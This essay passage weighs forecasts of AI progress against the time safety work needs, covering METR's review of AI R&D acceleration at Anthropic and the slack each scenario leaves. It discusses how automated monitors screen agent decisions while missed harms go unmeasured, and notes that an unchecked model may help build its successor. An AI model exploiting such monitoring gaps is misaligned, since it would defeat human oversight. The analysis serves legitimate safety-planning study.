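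| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. It is fairer to say that both groups missed one large development than that they made four separate mistakes. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

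The forecasters overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Their better forecasts on AI may be due partly to optimism about their own subject, as well as to knowledge of it.

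Both groups did much better overall than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. That ranking covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how the public sample did on the AI questions alone.

A typical expert or superforecaster also did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly. Still, a funder with no technical knowledge could have done about as well as the specialists by extending the trend from good data.

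### What the public expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

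The panel also forecast the length of the longest tasks that AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. The medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed in May, METR estimated the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median, and more than seven months remained for AI to exceed the other two.

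Experts have made similar mistakes on other questions. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented below the article that 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so one lucky answer would move the score by almost seven points. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the error in the panel's mathematics forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026, Alpöge settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof he found with Claude.

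AI's forecasting ability is another example. Asked when AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark from 2024, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* stresses that many superforecasters who chose an early date thought the win would mean little. Many of the questions concern sport, weather and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment, and testers enter so many AI systems that one might win by chance. This argument is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' predictions. By July 2026 AI systems had matched the superforecasters on an evolving set of questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In September AI systems took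 first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants.

On these questions, the public expected slower progress than the experts did, and the experts often underestimated the pace too. This makes premise 5 harder to interpret, because a funder who thinks advanced AI is decades away may estimate the safety work accurately and still see no hurry to pay for it.

### The pace at Anthropic

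People who follow AI professionally were surprised again in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Their main conclusion, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast. It thought most of the increase came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

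Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers the strongest objection to be the philosopher Toby Ord's, that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the figure to about 1.4.

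In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is reasonable because developers in its earlier trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Even if the employees were right about their own work, research may not speed up as much, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a long training run.

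METR also criticised Anthropic's account. The company had set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research progress. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 on one indicator from the private data.

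The public wording was literally correct, but few readers would have guessed that "less than two" meant 1.97. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that mid-July's models posed low catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic soon announced that it had reached the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models. If a threshold is supposed to trigger safety work, recognising it three months late leaves three months less for that work.

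Several specialists admitted that they had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and thezvi reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the redacted report was "missing too much", and reports that most people in AI safety still put the extreme risks a few years away, not months.

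### Hard to build and hard to make safe

This record doesn't show that people exaggerate the difficulty of AI safety, even if it suggests that they exaggerate technical difficulty in AI. The superforecasters who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance were judging how hard it would be to build a system that solves such problems, not how many person-years it would take to show that the same system won't mislead its users.

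AI progress in mathematics can easily differ from progress in safety work. Mathematics problems have answers that can be checked, so developers can train a model on thousands of graded attempts. Nobody has a way to grade how a model will behave in situations that no tester has thought of. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is also of limited use for forecasting safety work, because it covers only well-specified tasks, and much of safety work is finding out what to specify.

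Greater ability may even add to the safety work. Overseers can check a model that answers questions one answer at a time, but a model that works alone for a day may take thousands of actions, some of them on systems that other people depend on.

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with the risk they estimated by 2100, so it didn't show whose views on the long-term dangers deserved more trust.

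The two kinds of difficulty do overlap where a safety task is itself well specified, as with the proofs whose cost ARIA overestimated.

### How five years of slack disappear

Suppose a government estimates that the safety work for a future AI system will take five years and expects the system to arrive in ten, which leaves five years of slack. If the work overruns by 40% and takes seven years, but the system arrives in six, the work will finish a year late.

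| | System arrives in year 10 | System arrives in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work takes 5 years | 5 years of slack | 1 year of slack |
| Safety work takes 7 years | 3 years of slack | 1 year short |

Neither mistake alone would have caused the shortfall. In this example, the AI arrived four years earlier than forecast and the safety work took two years longer than estimated, so the error in the AI forecast removed twice as much time.

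If progress continues at the expected pace for two years and then doubles in speed, the remaining eight years of progress take four, which is enough for the system to arrive in year 6. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, the system would arrive a little after year 8, and the seven-year safety programme would finish with about a year to spare. At three times, the programme would be more than two years late. The break-even point is a speed-up of 1.6, which lies between Ord's figure and METR's, so in this example whether the safety work finishes in time depends on which reading of the benchmark scores is right.

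These calculations are optimistic for the government because they assume that all the safety work can be done before the system exists. Some tests can only be run on the system itself. If those tests take a year, a system that arrives in year 10 can't be ready before year 11, even though the research had five years of slack.

Faster development also leaves less time for those tests between models. If a company builds a new model every 12 months and needs three months to check it, checking takes a quarter of the cycle, or half if the cycle shrinks to six months. Rodriguez adds that the unchecked model may already be helping to build its successor.

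### If AI speeds up the safety work too

One reply is that AI will speed up safety research as well. In the example, five years of safety work remain after year 2, when the pace of AI development doubles. If the pace of safety work also doubles, the remaining work takes two and a half years, and the government finishes in the middle of year 5, a year and a half before the system arrives. A speed-up of only 1.25 times would be enough to finish on time.

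AI already does some safety work at a scale people couldn't match. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system picked out transcripts for further review, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. At one second per decision, reviewing every decision by hand would have taken about 160 person-years. These figures don't measure how many harmful decisions the monitors missed, which is needed to support a safety claim.

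The reply succeeds only if AI speeds up the parts of the work that take longest. Suppose AI makes one of the five remaining years of work ten times as fast and leaves the other four unchanged. The total falls to 4.1 years, and the government still finishes slightly late. If AI writes test code quickly but experts need just as long to decide what to test and what the results mean, most of the work may take almost as long as before.

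Companies also have to give safety enough of the AI labour. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety. Within the AI-driven part of that work, safety's share was about 12%, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that safety was getting more than its usual share of the new AI labour. Both figures are conservative estimates, and Business Today notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Extra AI labour would speed up that research the least.

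People must also be able to trust the results of automated alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes this obstacle. If people have to redo the studies to find a shared mistake, automation saves no time.

Finally, AI help with safety work has to come early enough to be useful. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The same model could shorten the safety work and also bring forward the system that the work is meant to make safe. If the model arrives only a few months before that system, even a very large speed-up in safety work will have little time to take effect.

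A developer can also gain time by delaying the system. In the example, a one-year delay removes the shortfall, whether or not AI helps with the research. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, while METR was still inside Anthropic measuring how much the company had sped up. thezvi argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a good plan has to work whether the crucial developments come in 2027 or much later. For a funder, that means paying early for work that takes years to finish, such as training experts and developing tests, and keeping some money for systems that don't exist yet.
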